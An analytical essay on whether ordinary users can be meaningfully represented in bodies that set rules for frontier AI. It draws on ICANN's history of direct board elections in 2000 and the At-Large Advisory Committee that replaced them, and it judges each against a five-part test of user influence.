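# Can ordinary users be meaningfully represented in the bodies that set rules for frontier AI? Evidence from internet naming

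## What is ICANN, and what would count as real influence over a body like it?

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. No legislature gave it powers, yet since 1998 it has made rules that bind holders of .com and .org names worldwide. Internet users have wanted a say in those rules from the start, and ICANN has tried to give them one through direct elections to its board, an advisory committee, a share in legal powers over the board, and independent review of its decisions.

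A similar problem now arises for artificial intelligence. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that make them are called frontier developers. At the end of 2026, companies and governments are designing bodies to set safety rules for these models. One possible form is the self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry that writes and enforces the industry's rules, usually under a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Few of the proposals explain how the public would share in the decisions, a question on which ICANN offers more than twenty-five years of evidence.

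### Names, the root and rule by contract

A domain name is the readable label in an internet address, such as miami.edu in www.miami.edu, or the part after the @ sign in an email address. Computers find one another by number, so every name must correspond to a number. Every name also needs a single holder, because otherwise messages to one address could go to different people. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, the law professor Froomkin (2000) explained how the system meets both needs.

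To keep names unique, each ending, such as .org, has a single operator, called the registry, that holds the master list. A registrar sells names under that ending. To sell a name, it checks the registry's list, marks the name as taken and records the contact details of the buyer, called the registrant.

To turn a name into a number, a computer first sends a query to a nearby name server, usually one that the user's internet provider runs. If that server does not have the answer, the query moves up a chain. The top of the chain is a small file called the root zone, which lists every ending and the address of the machine that holds that ending's master list. In 2000 the file had 252 entries, and thirteen sets of machines called root servers gave out copies of it.

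Nothing technical stops anyone from publishing a rival root. Alternative endings already existed in 2000, and anyone could reach them by changing an obscure setting. Hardly anyone did, because the dominant name-server program came preset with the thirteen root servers, and the engineers who ran those servers feared a split in the network. The root's authority therefore rests on convenience and very strong habit. If the root file omits an ending, most of the world cannot reach it or any name sold under it.

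Whoever controls the root can therefore set conditions for inclusion in it. ICANN disclaims any regulatory authority from governments in its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), and it needs none because it can impose its conditions through contracts. The legal scholar Post describes how these contracts connect in *Internet Infrastructure and IP Censorship*. Registries promise to deal only with registrars that ICANN has accredited. To get accredited, registrars promise to enforce ICANN's policies and to sell names only to registrants who also accept them.

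A small charity that buys a .org name agrees that if a trademark owner anywhere in the world objects to the name, the dispute goes to an arbitration provider that ICANN has approved. If the arbitrator rules against the charity, the registrar must carry out the order. In ICANN's early years, the charity would also have agreed to publish its address and telephone number in a public database. Control of the root brought in money too, because registrars promised contributions in return for the right to sell .com, .org and .net names.

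The US Department of Commerce, which had called for ICANN's creation, described its work as technical coordination. If so, users have little need for representation, since private groups routinely set technical standards without elections. Froomkin agreed that part of ICANN's work was technical coordination but called the rest "government regulation in all but name". His is the stronger argument, because a rule about who keeps a disputed name, or whose telephone number strangers can read, helps some people and harms others, and engineering cannot settle whose interests should prevail.

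### How ICANN began and who sits where

While the internet was small, volunteers and US government contractors ran the naming system, and the government made little use of the control its funding gave it. Then good .com names ran short. Speculators registered other people's trademarks and held them for profit, trademark owners fought proposals for new endings such as .shop, and European governments objected to one country controlling a resource their economies would depend on. In June 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy statement, the White Paper, that called for a private non-profit corporation to take over the system.

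*What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who took part in the arguments that followed. Mueller says that Jon Postel, the computer scientist who led the old arrangement, gathered a board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily" and announced it as ICANN. Critics, including Mueller, asked who would hold the board accountable and demanded elections. The department partly agreed and told ICANN to create a membership with some role in choosing directors. It then lent ICANN authority over the root, but could take that authority back with 120 days' notice.

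According to the reference site ICANNWiki, ICANN's first bylaws provided for a temporary advisory committee on membership to work out how users at large should be represented. Two years later, Froomkin found that nine of the original unelected directors were still on the board, alongside nine selected by industry and technical groups, and that nobody represented individual users. In October 2000, users elected five directors, an experiment ICANN did not repeat. The US government kept its hold on ICANN until 1 October 2016. *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), from Mueller's Internet Governance Project, attributes this partly to ICANN's early instability and accountability problems.

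ICANN's board now has sixteen voting directors, who reach it by different routes.

| Voting seats | Who nominates | Whose views that body gathers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nominating Committee | Delegates from most parts of ICANN |
| 2 | Address Supporting Organization | The regional bodies that hand out numerical addresses |
| 2 | Country Code Names Supporting Organization | Operators of national endings |
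| 2 | Generic Names Supporting Organization | Registries, registrars, business, trademark interests, internet providers and non-commercial users |
| 1 | At-Large community | Individual internet users |
| 1 | None: the president sits by right of office | ICANN's management |

The three supporting organisations develop policy in their own fields. Four advisory committees bring in governments, security specialists, root server operators and individual users. The users' committee is the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which ICANN set up in 2002, after the elections ended. The Nominating Committee picks half the board, and ALAC selects five of the committee's eighteen voting delegates.

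Users thus fill one of the sixteen seats directly and have a minority voice in filling eight more. But under ICANN's bylaws, all directors, including the one users choose, serve as individuals with a duty to ICANN's best interests, "not as representatives" of the groups that nominated them.

### Representation and participation

Whether a seat like that represents anybody depends on what "represent" means. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) remains the usual starting point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the separate meanings Pitkin identified. Authorisation is the process that gives a representative the position. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative, or at least the representative's responsiveness to them. A representative may also *stand for* people, by resembling them or by being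 someone they accept as a symbol, or *act for* them, by advancing policies that serve their interests.

The At-Large community nominates ICANN's At-Large director, so there is authorisation. Resemblance is weak because every director must be able to work in written and spoken English, which excludes a great many internet users. When it comes to acting on users' behalf, the director's legal duty is to ICANN.

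Pitkin stressed that authorisation and accountability settle whether someone holds a position properly and can lose it, but not how well that person behaves in it. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge went further and argued that the threat of removal often fails to work. She thought people do better to choose a representative who already shares their aims, keep sanctions in reserve, and expect regular explanations. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks elections are enough, but the choice of representative remains just as important, because her model works only if the represented, or someone they trust, picked the right person.

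Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, came at the subject from practice. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had watched officials use the word "participation" for almost anything. The article ranks arrangements on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result:

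- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are not participation at all. Officials use committees to "educate" residents or to cure them of their supposed failings.
- Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism. People may hear, speak or even sit on a board, while officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are degrees of real power, from negotiated sharing up to residents who run the programme.

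Arnstein called consultation on its own "a window-dressing ritual", which is a little too strong for her own evidence. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops were overcharging them. Residents replied that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed on new credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the plan because the officials chose to listen. In New Haven, officials held a consultation meeting where they asked for a show of hands on whether anyone favoured a health clinic, and residents had no way to make them consult more seriously.

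Mueller similarly argues that ICANN escaped real accountability for years by offering participation instead, through working groups, comment periods and advisory committees that anyone could join.

### Five questions

A single ladder of participation is too simple for ICANN, where users may be well placed in one respect and powerless in another. Arnstein acknowledged that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. Five separate questions can replace the ladder, since an arrangement can do well on some and badly on others.

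The test for *choice* is whether users, or organisations they control, can both select and remove the people who speak for them. Pitkin calls these authorisation and accountability. A sympathetic outsider picked by a board fails this test, however good the outsider turns out to be. Users can have this control through elections or in other ways, such as through a consumer association whose members can vote out its officers. Campaign groups that nobody elected are a harder case, since they may do users a great deal of good but users do not control them. *Self-Authorized Representatives* discusses how unclear it is how to judge a claim to speak for others when the claimant faces neither election nor the threat of removal.

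Users have influence over the *agenda* if they can force the body to consider something. Arnstein's best illustration of lacking this influence is a series of surveys in which poor mothers told officials they most wanted small playgrounds. Nobody had told them that free prepaid health insurance was possible. People who can only answer the questions put to them may answer sincerely and still leave out what they need most. Residents of the Model Cities neighbourhood in Philadelphia, by contrast, could initiate their own plans.

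Philadelphia also shows that the test under *vote* is whether users can change or block a result. The residents' council held only five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. That minority still had influence because the city's planning agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. Arnstein classed this as partnership, but she classed the appointment of a few hand-picked poor people to a board as placation, one rung lower, because the majority could outvote them. One seat in sixteen therefore proves little either way unless we know whether any decision depends on it.

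*Means* covers information, money and time, without which formal rights are of little use. The Philadelphia council received more than $20,000 a month, which it used to hire organisers and planners and to pay its leaders $7 a meeting. Elsewhere, residents attended three to five meetings a week, often without learning that they could claim for babysitting and travel, and relied on advice from the same city agencies they were supposed to check. New Haven went furthest, giving a neighbourhood corporation $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant to hire its own staff.

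The last question is about *remedy*, meaning what happens if the body breaks its own rules. Arnstein's ladder has no rung for this; the question comes from administrative law. A US agency that makes rules must give notice, take comments and face review in court. Froomkin's central charge was that the Commerce Department had avoided all three by obtaining rules through ICANN. A real remedy needs someone entitled to complain, a judge the body does not control, and a ruling the body must follow.

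The test measures influence, which is narrower than Pitkin's idea of acting for people. A wise board could serve users well while giving them no power, and users with power could make bad choices. A higher score also does not always mean a better design. Arnstein listed the objections to community control, including higher cost, fragmented services, a poor fit with professional standards, and openings for opportunists, and did not dismiss them. A body with urgent technical decisions to make may have good reasons not to put some of them to a users' vote. It should then be possible to say which power users lack and why.

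### Who is an ordinary user?

Each question depends on who the users are, and ICANN's rules affect people in very different positions. Registrants hold names and have signed contracts. Many more people hold no name but rely on names to reach a bank, a school or a friend. Others neither hold names nor use them but are still affected. If a clinic's name stops working, its patients suffer, including any who have never been online. These groups' interests can clash. When ICANN required registrants to publish their contact details, people who wanted to know who was behind a website benefited, but registrants lost privacy.

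"Users" are the people who use a technology, and the "affected public" is everyone who bears its consequences. The two groups differ more for AI than for domain names. An employer may use an AI model to screen a job applicant who has never opened a chatbot, and an accident or attack involving a frontier model could also harm people who do not use one. A rule-making body could therefore give a developer's customers real influence without giving the affected public any. Those customers might well vote for cheaper and less restricted models while other people bear part of the risk.

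The word "ordinary" is no easier to define. Large companies use the internet too, and one delegate on ICANN's Nominating Committee represents "large business users". ICANN's *What is the history of the ALAC?* describes ALAC as existing for "active" individual users. Being active already sets people apart, as does knowing enough about ICANN to follow its meetings. A 1968 staff study of Model Cities found that the residents who took part came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class, and that the unemployed, the young and the poorest were largely missing.

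An ordinary user is, roughly, someone who uses the technology, does not sell or regulate it, and does not earn a living by following its rules. This includes a volunteer in a local computer society but not a salaried consumer advocate. The advocate may still represent ordinary users, provided those users chose the advocate.

### A comment period put to the test

ICANN must publish a notice at least 21 days before its board adopts a policy that substantially affects the internet or third parties. People may comment, read one another's comments and reply to them. After voting, the board must publish its reasons and how each director voted.

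ICANN (2026) held two comment periods on its bylaws from 11 February to 30 March 2026. One proposal added a transitional article to the bylaws in response to community complaints that ICANN was not complying with its duty to hold certain reviews of its own work. The board approved the amendment on 3 May, and Jeffrey (2026) informed the groups entitled to notice in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Standard Bylaws Amendment*.

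The exercise narrowly passes on means. The proposals were online, taking part required no travel, and the comment period of nearly seven weeks was long enough to read a proposal and write a reply. But a newcomer would have had to find out what the reviews were without paid help.

The comment process fails on choice, because commenters represented only themselves and the directors who made the decision did not owe their seats to them. It comes closer on agenda. Complaints from the community had put the subject on the agenda, which is a form of influence, but ICANN drafted the remedy and decided what to ask, and a user with a more pressing worry had no way to make the board take it up. Commenters had no vote, since the board could have approved the amendment even if every comment had opposed it. They can expect an explanation in return, the lighter form of accountability that Mansbridge described.

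Finally, commenting does not give people a remedy. A board that reads every objection and proceeds anyway has broken no rule, so there is nothing to appeal. When the complaint is that ICANN has not kept to its bylaws, as it was here, commenters can repeat it but cannot force ICANN to comply. ICANN has procedures for rejecting certain board decisions and for independent review, but they are open only to particular groups and to claimants who meet the entry conditions, and submitting a comment does not qualify anyone to use them.

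## What happened when internet users elected ICANN's directors?

Elections were part of ICANN's original design. The 1998 bylaws provided for nineteen directors. Three supporting organisations, for names, addresses and technical standards, would choose nine, and the president would hold one seat. Internet users would choose the other nine, called at-large directors, by a method not yet settled. Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues noted in *ICANN's Global Elections* (2000) that the original bylaws left the article on membership blank, reserving it for when the corporation had members. Meanwhile, nine appointed directors filled the users' seats.

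### From nine seats to five

In May 1999 ICANN's temporary Membership Advisory Committee recommended global elections. According to ICANN's own history, the committee suggested starting with one director from each of five world regions. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), by a group of researchers called the NGO and Academic ICANN Study (NAIS), describes how the board at first chose indirect elections instead. In August 1999 ICANN's staff proposed a council between users and the board, and the board decided that members would elect eighteen councillors, who would then choose the nine directors. The motive was partly legal, because under California law members of a non-profit may be able to sue its leaders on the corporation's behalf. A legal analysis suggested that ICANN could avoid such suits if members did not elect directors themselves.

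Berman and Harshbarger led two American public-interest groups, and their report argued against this plan because voters would lose interest and could not hold councillors to account for the directors they picked. At a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, the board agreed to a compromise. Users would elect five directors that year, and ICANN would then study the results and hold no more elections until the study was finished. The limit of five seats reassured people who feared a bad result, because the winners would be a minority on a board of nineteen.

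The staff then drafted bylaws that would have cut the users' nine seats to five and eventually to none. After protests at a meeting in Yokohama in July, the board kept all nine seats until late 2002, but the election rules still expired after one use. Four of the original appointed directors therefore stayed in seats meant for elected directors, and critics called them "board squatters".

### The election of 2000

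Registration ran from 25 February to 31 July 2000. As CBS News reported, anyone aged sixteen or over with an e-mail address and a postal address could vote, and membership was free. ICANN e-mailed each applicant a member number and password, and sent a PIN by post. Applicants had to enter all three on ICANN's website to activate their membership. Sending the PIN by post was meant to stop people from collecting votes by opening extra e-mail accounts.

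The board had planned for 5,000 members or a little more, and the servers could handle about 100 registrations a day. By July, applications were arriving at ten times that rate, and after an upgrade ICANN took 24,310 in one day. ICANN (2000) admitted in its press releases that many people had been unable to register near the end of the registration period. The Carter Center (2000), a democracy organisation that observed the vote, thought this might well have affected thousands of people.

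Much of this demand came from campaigns that ICANN did not run. On 22 May there were 16,919 applications (McCullagh 2000). A quarter came from Germany, where the magazine *Der Spiegel* was urging readers to sign up, and only 1,832 came from the Asia-Pacific region. Ten weeks later, after organised recruitment in Japan, the Asia-Pacific total was 93,782. ICANN's own outreach relied on a volunteer task force of nearly eighty people. Its African members had no funding from ICANN, and nobody registered in eight of Africa's fifty-four countries.

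Candidates could reach the ballot in two ways. The board appointed a Nominating Committee, which heard from more than 400 people and chose eighteen candidates. Anyone else needed endorsements from 2% of the activated members in their region, with a minimum of twenty endorsements from at least two countries. ICANN's Election Committee had first proposed 10%, which critics thought no outsider could reach. Of the 161 people who sought endorsements, at least one succeeded in every region. However, each ballot had only seven places, and the Nominating Committee, which users had not chosen, decided how many were left for the users' own candidates. It filled its share first, taking two places in Africa and five in Europe without giving reasons.

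ICANN refused to give candidates the members' e-mail addresses, citing privacy. Candidates had web pages and a question forum instead, mostly in English. From 1 to 10 October, members ranked the candidates for their region online. If nobody had a majority, the candidate in last place dropped out and those votes passed to the voters' next choices. A software fault stopped about 2,800 people from voting on the first day, though nearly all returned. The system failed again in the final hour. The Carter Center still judged the elections "reasonably free, open, and competitive".

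| Region | Registered by 31 July | Activated by 8 September | Voted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor, Ghana |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, Japan |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, United States |
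| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | |

The figure of 76,000 people often mentioned in accounts of the election is the number who activated their memberships by the deadline, which was 76,183 according to ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000). More than twice as many had registered, and fewer than half as many voted. However, ICANN announced that more than 76,000 users had "registered", and Palfrey (2004), in *The End of the Experiment*, wrote at one point that 76,000 had "participated", though the article gives the correct breakdown elsewhere. The number of registrations is uncertain because ICANN's count on closing day was preliminary. NAIS counted 176,837, of which 33,043 were invalid, nearly half of them duplicates.

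Three of the winners, Katoh, Campos and Quaynor, were the Nominating Committee's candidates. Katoh, who worked for Fujitsu, won 13,913 votes, while Quaynor won with only 67. Europe elected Müller-Maguhn and North America elected Auerbach, both critics of ICANN who had reached the ballot through endorsements. Internet News' *ICANN Names Names* described Müller-Maguhn as a hacker and a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco, had called for ICANN's president and general counsel to resign. He received 1,074 of the 3,449 North American votes, apparently counting only first choices, and won after five rounds of transfers. The runner-up there, Barbara Simons, was also a reformer.

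### Five votes out of nineteen

The elected directors' terms ran from November 2000 to 15 December 2002. Like the other directors, they could speak and vote on everything, but they could not win a vote without the support of at least five of the other directors.

Dissent was rare on this board. In *Public Participation in ICANN*, Palfrey and colleagues counted 723 resolutions in ICANN's early years, of which 597 passed with no vote against. Only ten of the 42 directors who had served ever voted no. The board also gave little weight to public opposition. In August 2002, with the elected directors in office, it approved a plan by VeriSign, the company that ran .com, to sell places in a queue for names that might become free, even though public comments were overwhelmingly hostile and the council of ICANN's domain-name organisation had recommended rejection.

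Auerbach had more success with a power that did not require a board majority. California law gives each director of a non-profit corporation the right to inspect its records. When Auerbach asked to see ICANN's, management insisted that he first accept its conditions on confidentiality. He refused, and in March 2002 he sued in a Los Angeles court with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In July the judge ordered ICANN to give him access.

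This was a real gain because NAIS had found that the board's unpaid volunteers depended heavily on staff for information and advice. Appointed directors had the same legal right, but Auerbach had won his seat by promising to challenge the management. But by the time of the ruling, he had been a director for about twenty months and had less than five left.

### The case against a second election

In January 2001, ICANN's board appointed an At-Large Study Committee led by Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden. NAIS studied the same election independently, and the two groups reached very different conclusions.

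The two studies disagreed first over fraud. In its *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001), the At-Large Study Committee said it had found no way to run a purely online vote of e-mail users and be even moderately confident that it had kept out fraud. It argued that adding mailed letters could ruin ICANN financially. The cost argument was weak. In *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), NAIS reported that the 2000 election had cost $350,000. Even a membership costing $1 million would have added less than four cents to the price of each .com name. Neither side had much evidence about fraud. NAIS could not estimate how much had occurred or check whether the PIN letters had worked, because the data were missing or inaccessible.

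There was better evidence for the worry that an organised group could capture seats meant for everyone. Germany had more registrations than all other European countries combined, and a German won. In Asia-Pacific, the Japanese candidate took 79% of the vote. NAIS replied that the regional system limited the damage, since a national campaign could win one seat but would struggle to win all five. It also found no sign that companies had captured the North American seat, which many had feared. Nobody could measure national voting directly, because ICANN's turnout data had no breakdown by country.

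The regional boundaries made this problem worse. Voters in India, Israel and Indonesia shared a single director with Japan, where a recruitment drive had taken place. Japanese users did nothing wrong by voting, but the result gave others in the region little reason to feel represented. NAIS accepted that the next election would need safeguards against national capture.

Palfrey calculated that fewer than 0.01% of the world's 375 million internet users had voted, but turnout among eligible members was 44%, and election.com, which ran the ballot, said that 13–18% was normal in private elections of this kind. The small numbers matter because 67 votes are easy to organise and were enough to win a seat for a whole continent. But they are a poor argument against holding elections, since the four appointed directors still in user seats had received no votes. ICANN was partly responsible for the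 low numbers because its servers were overloaded and its outreach was weak. But some people whom NAIS interviewed in North America doubted that any campaign could raise turnout enough for political legitimacy, given how obscure ICANN's work was.

Defining the electorate was even harder. NAIS described a range of possible electorates, from domain name holders to all internet users to people who might use the internet in future. It favoured the broadest definition because current rules will also bind future users. Bildt's committee wanted voters whom ICANN could identify and who had a direct stake in domain names.

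Some objected to elections of any kind. Mike Roberts, ICANN's president at the time of the vote, complained that people were calling it a global election when "we're a small company with a limited mission". Others feared that an elected board would start to behave like a legislature and regulate speech or privacy. NAIS took this concern seriously, but answered that ICANN was already making policy and needed public consent for it. To keep the board from overreaching, it favored writing binding limits into ICANN's charter.

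Palfrey was sceptical for a different reason, arguing that a board with a few elected members is a "semidemocracy", in which the unelected majority keeps control and can remove the elected members when they become inconvenient. On the harshest reading, such elections are "placative politics", which give critics a title but no power. That describes what happened after 2000 fairly well, but it is an objection to electing only a few members, and the 1998 plan would have given users nearly half the board.

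### Bildt's proposal and Lynn's

In November 2001, Bildt's committee proposed keeping the elections but narrowing the electorate. Only individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee would vote, at least at first. They would elect six of the nineteen directors, one from each of six regions, with the old Asia-Pacific region split in two. Members would also elect regional councils within a new supporting organisation, which would give users a role in policy between elections.

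The committee argued that domain name holders were easier to verify, because most had already paid a registrar, and that they had a tangible interest in ICANN's decisions. It admitted that the check was not foolproof and asked ICANN to look for a way to admit other users. Still, the proposal would have limited a vote meant for all users to people who held domain names.

Critics objected to the committee as well as to its plan. Froomkin told Wagner (*ALSC Chair Defends ICANN Report*, 2001) that its members included opponents of user representation and some neutrals, but nobody on record in favour. Bildt replied that ICANN had deliberately chosen newcomers to the debate and had asked them to start afresh. He said of the bylaws that promised nine seats, "they're not the 10 Commandments". Hans Klein, who chaired Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, told the committee that equal numbers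 of user and industry directors had been a basic condition of handing the system to a private body. Wagner's *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?* (2001) reports that everyone who answered a straw poll on the committee's online forum wanted to keep all nine seats. People who join such forums are hardly typical, but the poll casts doubt on the committee's hope for a consensus.

Bildt's committee had looked for a safer way to hold elections, but in February 2002 Stuart Lynn, Roberts's successor as ICANN's president, proposed dropping them altogether. His *Case for Reform* still let users organise themselves into forums that could take part in ICANN's policy councils. CircleID's *The At-Large*, an account by the activist Bruce Young, describes the users' anger at learning that government representatives would replace their directors.

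Two members of Bildt's committee, Esther Dyson and Pindar Wong, responded by helping activists start an independent users' organisation, ICANNATLARGE.COM. They hoped to show the board that users could organise and need not be feared. Public comments on Lynn's proposals were almost all hostile, according to Palfrey, but the board moved roughly in Lynn's direction. In October 2002 it adopted new bylaws that made ALAC the users' channel instead, and the five elected directors left in December.

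### The elected directors and the five-part test

The election gave users more choice than anything else ICANN had tried. Users picked the directors and could put their own candidates on the ballot, and in two regions they elected people whom ICANN's management was unlikely to have chosen. But users could remove a director only by voting for someone else at the next election, and ICANN never held another, so the winners never had to answer to their voters.

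Users' influence over the agenda depended on what their directors chose to raise. Members had no way to instruct a director or collectively submit a proposal. NAIS recommended an elected members' council and a secretariat to fill this gap, but found that ICANN had essentially dismantled the membership after the vote.

Amending ICANN's bylaws required a two-thirds majority, or thirteen votes on a full board of nineteen. Nine user directors voting together could have blocked any amendment. The cut to five seats took away that power, and the six seats that Bildt's committee proposed would not have restored it. The committee saw that the other directors might abolish the user seats, so it asked for a rule that would require the user directors' support for such a change.

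The board ended elections by amending the bylaws. The five elected directors could not have stopped it even if they had all agreed. Nine might have, though perhaps not, since three of the five winners had been the Nominating Committee's own candidates.

Users had few *means* at their disposal. Voting was free, but it required web access, and many Africans who were online had only e-mail. Candidates could not write to the electorate. The elected directors were volunteers who depended on the staff they were supposed to oversee, and Auerbach had to sue to see ICANN's records.

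His case is also the best evidence on *remedy*. He had a legal right, and an independent judge issued an order that ICANN had to obey. Ordinary members had nothing comparable. When ICANN missed the deadline its own bylaws set for studying the election, NAIS saw little apparent consequence. Users could complain when the board closed the elections, but they could not make it hold another.

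## What did users get when the elections ended?

ICANN's board appointed the first members of ALAC, the advisory committee that replaced elections. According to ICANN, the present system dates from June 2007, when the last members chosen by the users' regional organisations took their seats. For about four years after the elected directors left, individual users chose no directors or committee members.

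### From one user to the board

ICANN accredits local organisations as At-Large Structures. These might be computer clubs, consumer groups or chapters of the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes internet access. The structures in each of ICANN's five world regions form a Regional At-Large Organisation (RALO). Each RALO picks two of ALAC's fifteen members, and ICANN's Nominating Committee picks the other five, one per region.

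ICANN's *At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC)* lists 274 structures and 270 individual members in 115 countries and regions in 2026. Individual members are people who belong to no structure. A year earlier, ICANN had counted 267 structures and 230 individual members.

Suppose a blogger in Latin America thinks the yearly price of her .com name is too high. Others in At-Large agree. In 2024, Nat Cohen of Washington, DC, replied to Leibovitch's *What could have been, and what can still be* on At-Large's mailing lists. Cohen argued that VeriSign gets more than $10 a year per name for services that the operator of .org buys for $1.50, and that the difference adds up to over $1 billion a year.

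How the blogger joins depends on her region. According to ICANN's *Individual Members*, four regions have procedures for accepting individuals, but Latin America and the Caribbean is still developing one. In North America, she could submit a statement of interest for the region's leaders to assess (ICANN, *NARALO ALSes and Unaffiliated Members*). In Latin America, she needs to join an accredited group, called an At-Large Structure. If none suits her, she can organise a group and apply for accreditation. *Review of the ICANN At-Large Community* (Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues, 2017) describes the nine-step process, in which ICANN's staff check the group's references and finances, the RALO gives its view and ALAC votes, all within 90 days.

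Next she has to interest other people. At-Large's policy working groups are generally open to any participant, so she can argue her case there. Otherwise her structure's representative can take the complaint to the RALO, whose leaders can take it to ALAC. If ALAC decides to adopt a statement, the statement goes to the board as advice, which the board may decline.

In 2000 an ordinary user could vote for an ICANN director herself. Now, if she belongs to an At-Large structure, three selections separate her from the one director At-Large chooses. Her structure picks its representative, the structures in her region pick their ALAC members and chair, and those people join their counterparts from the other regions to pick the director. The eight directors chosen by the Nominating Committee are one step further away, and ALAC appoints only some of that committee's delegates.

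### What ALAC can do, and what became of its advice

ALAC may advise on anything ICANN does that affects individual users. It has delegates on the Nominating Committee and sends liaisons to other ICANN groups, where they can argue for its positions but not vote. ICANN hired Westlake Consulting for the first outside review of ALAC, and the resulting *Independent Review of the At-Large Advisory Committee* (2008) describes these channels as "tortuous but extensive". Since 2010, At-Large has also chosen a voting director.

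It is hard to establish how much difference the advice makes. The second outside review, by Mackenzie and colleagues at the consultancy ITEMS International, found 364 pieces of "advice" in At-Large's archive for 2003 to 2016, but these included letters and routine comments as well as warnings to the board. In the review's survey, about 80% of respondents inside and outside At-Large thought ICANN took the advice into account at least somewhat. The reviewers also heard widely that the board thanked ALAC for its advice but did not always heed it. Opinions cannot establish the advice's effect without a record of each piece and what the board did with it.

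ALAC (2017) argued in its draft reply that formal advice to the board was the wrong thing to count. It had sent fewer than five such statements in three years, and it regarded having to send one as a sign of failure, because by then the board might have little room to change the outcome. It did most of its work earlier, in consultations and working groups. This is sensible, but it means outsiders have little way to check ALAC's influence.

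ALAC also became less active in ICANN's public consultations, responding to 35 of 62 in 2012 and 16 of 46 in 2016. ALAC said the decline showed it was choosing its subjects carefully. Férdeline, a member of ICANN's Non-Commercial Users Constituency, which also speaks for users, saw it as a sign that ALAC was contributing less each year.

In 2007 ALAC asked ICANN to look into "domain tasting", in which speculators registered enormous numbers of names, kept the few that earned advertising money, and cancelled the rest within five days for a full refund. The request started a policy process, and in 2008 ICANN's board adopted a rule that made mass cancellations expensive. The practice all but disappeared. Trademark owners also wanted the practice stopped, so the case shows that ALAC could put a subject on the agenda, but not that it could win alone.

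ALAC had less success with the price of .com. In 2005 ICANN proposed to settle its lawsuits with VeriSign by giving it a new contract to run .com. ALAC criticised the deal at a meeting with the board in Vancouver, which *ALAC Meets the ICANN Board* (Seltzer 2005) describes as their first in three years. ICANN renegotiated parts of the contract, and in February 2006 the board approved it, including VeriSign's right to raise prices. VeriSign had a great deal of money at stake, and ALAC had nothing to bargain with.

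### One seat on the board

Until 2010, ALAC's liaison could speak at board meetings but not vote. Many in At-Large wanted a vote, but Westlake Consulting advised against it. The firm argued that a liaison could commit fully to the users' cause, whereas a voting director would owe a duty to ICANN, which would dilute ALAC's influence. It also expected a vote to make the board more confrontational, since good boards mostly decide by consensus.

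A working group of the board rejected this advice and called for two voting seats (ICANN, 2009). According to ICANNWiki, most people who commented on the proposal supported seats for users. A second working group then cut the number to one and abolished the liaison's position in exchange for that seat. ICANN's *At-Large Voting Director* (2009) calls this a compromise among the group's members.

Westlake Consulting had a point about duty, since the At-Large director of the time reminded Mackenzie and colleagues several times that ICANN's interests came first. But the argument from consensus is weaker than it looks, because people seeking agreement have more reason to accommodate someone whose vote they may need. One vote in sixteen gives a director only a little of that influence. Supporters of a second At-Large seat told Mackenzie and colleagues that the three supporting organisations had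 two seats each. Opponents answered that other advisory committees had none, and that ALAC already had influence through the Nominating Committee.

The latest selection took six months, according to ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection Home*. One At-Large committee managed the process, while another met fifteen times and interviewed each applicant for 45 minutes. All four applicants reached the final slate. RALOs could have added names, and anyone in the community could question the candidates in writing or at a live session. The fifteen ALAC members and five RALO chairs then voted and chose Justine Chew, a Malaysian lawyer active in ICANN since 2012, for a three-year term beginning in October 2026.

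Twenty people chose the users' director, and five of them had joined ALAC through the Nominating Committee. The twenty probably knew far more about the candidates than most voters did in 2000, and they could judge Chew on a long record in ICANN's working groups. The newer method has also lasted, unlike the election.

### Who fills the posts?

Mackenzie and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people and received 242 complete survey replies from 74 countries. The most common complaint they heard about At-Large was that the same few people kept trading positions in it, which some called "musical chairs". A participant from Latin America compared the leaders to royalty and everyone else to peasants. In the survey, 58% of respondents from the board and other ICANN groups said At-Large's members mainly acted in their own interests.

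Some of these critics had reasons to be hostile, since At-Large competes with other groups for money and for the right to speak for users. The survey's respondents were also self-selected. Férdeline gave the 58% as the view of survey respondents in general, but among At-Large's own respondents the figure was 30%. Even so, At-Large's members were hardly more confident in their structures. Half thought the structures did not adequately represent users' opinions, and only 4% fully agreed that they did.

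Inactive structures were part of the problem. In 2016 a third of the 211 structures were Internet Society chapters, and RALO leaders estimated that 37% of those chapters did little or nothing in At-Large. Westlake Consulting had also found many inactive structures in 2008 and suggested that they had little incentive to take part. The number of structures has since risen to 274, but that is weak evidence of wider participation if nobody checks which ones are active.

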